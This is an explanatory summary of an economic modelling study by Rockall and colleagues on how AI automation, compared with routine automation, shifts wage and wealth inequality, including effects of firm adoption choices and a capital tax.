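Routine automation took work from people at the bottom and middle of the pay scale, so it widened wage gaps and wealth gaps together. AI takes work from people higher up, which narrows wage gaps, but wealth gaps grow at least as much as before. The German wage records from before ChatGPT fit the result for routine automation but not the result for AI, though few firms used AI at the time.

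The fall in the wage Gini depends on assuming that AI only replaces exposed workers' labor. When Rockall and colleagues allow AI to make some of these workers more productive, high earners lose less and low earners gain less, or even lose. They find that high earners' jobs are especially likely to benefit in this way. Wage inequality then falls by less, and may not fall at all. Wealth inequality still rises in this version of the model, so that result is firmer, but it assumes that returns to capital stay high. If investors could easily expand the supply of computing power and other capital, competition would push returns back down and leave more of the gain to workers.

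In the version described so far, firms adopt AI at a fixed rate. When Rockall and colleagues let firms choose how much to adopt, firms adopt more, because replacing expensive labour saves more money. Output grows faster and wealth inequality rises further. Letting firms choose also makes it more costly to reduce inequality through taxes. In their model, a 15 percent tax on capital lowers the wage Gini by 3.4 points and the wealth Gini by 3.7, but it cuts output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. Those losses are nearly twice as large as the same tax would have caused during routine automation. The figures depend on how strongly firms cut back on AI when it becomes more expensive, and there is little evidence yet on how real firms would respond.
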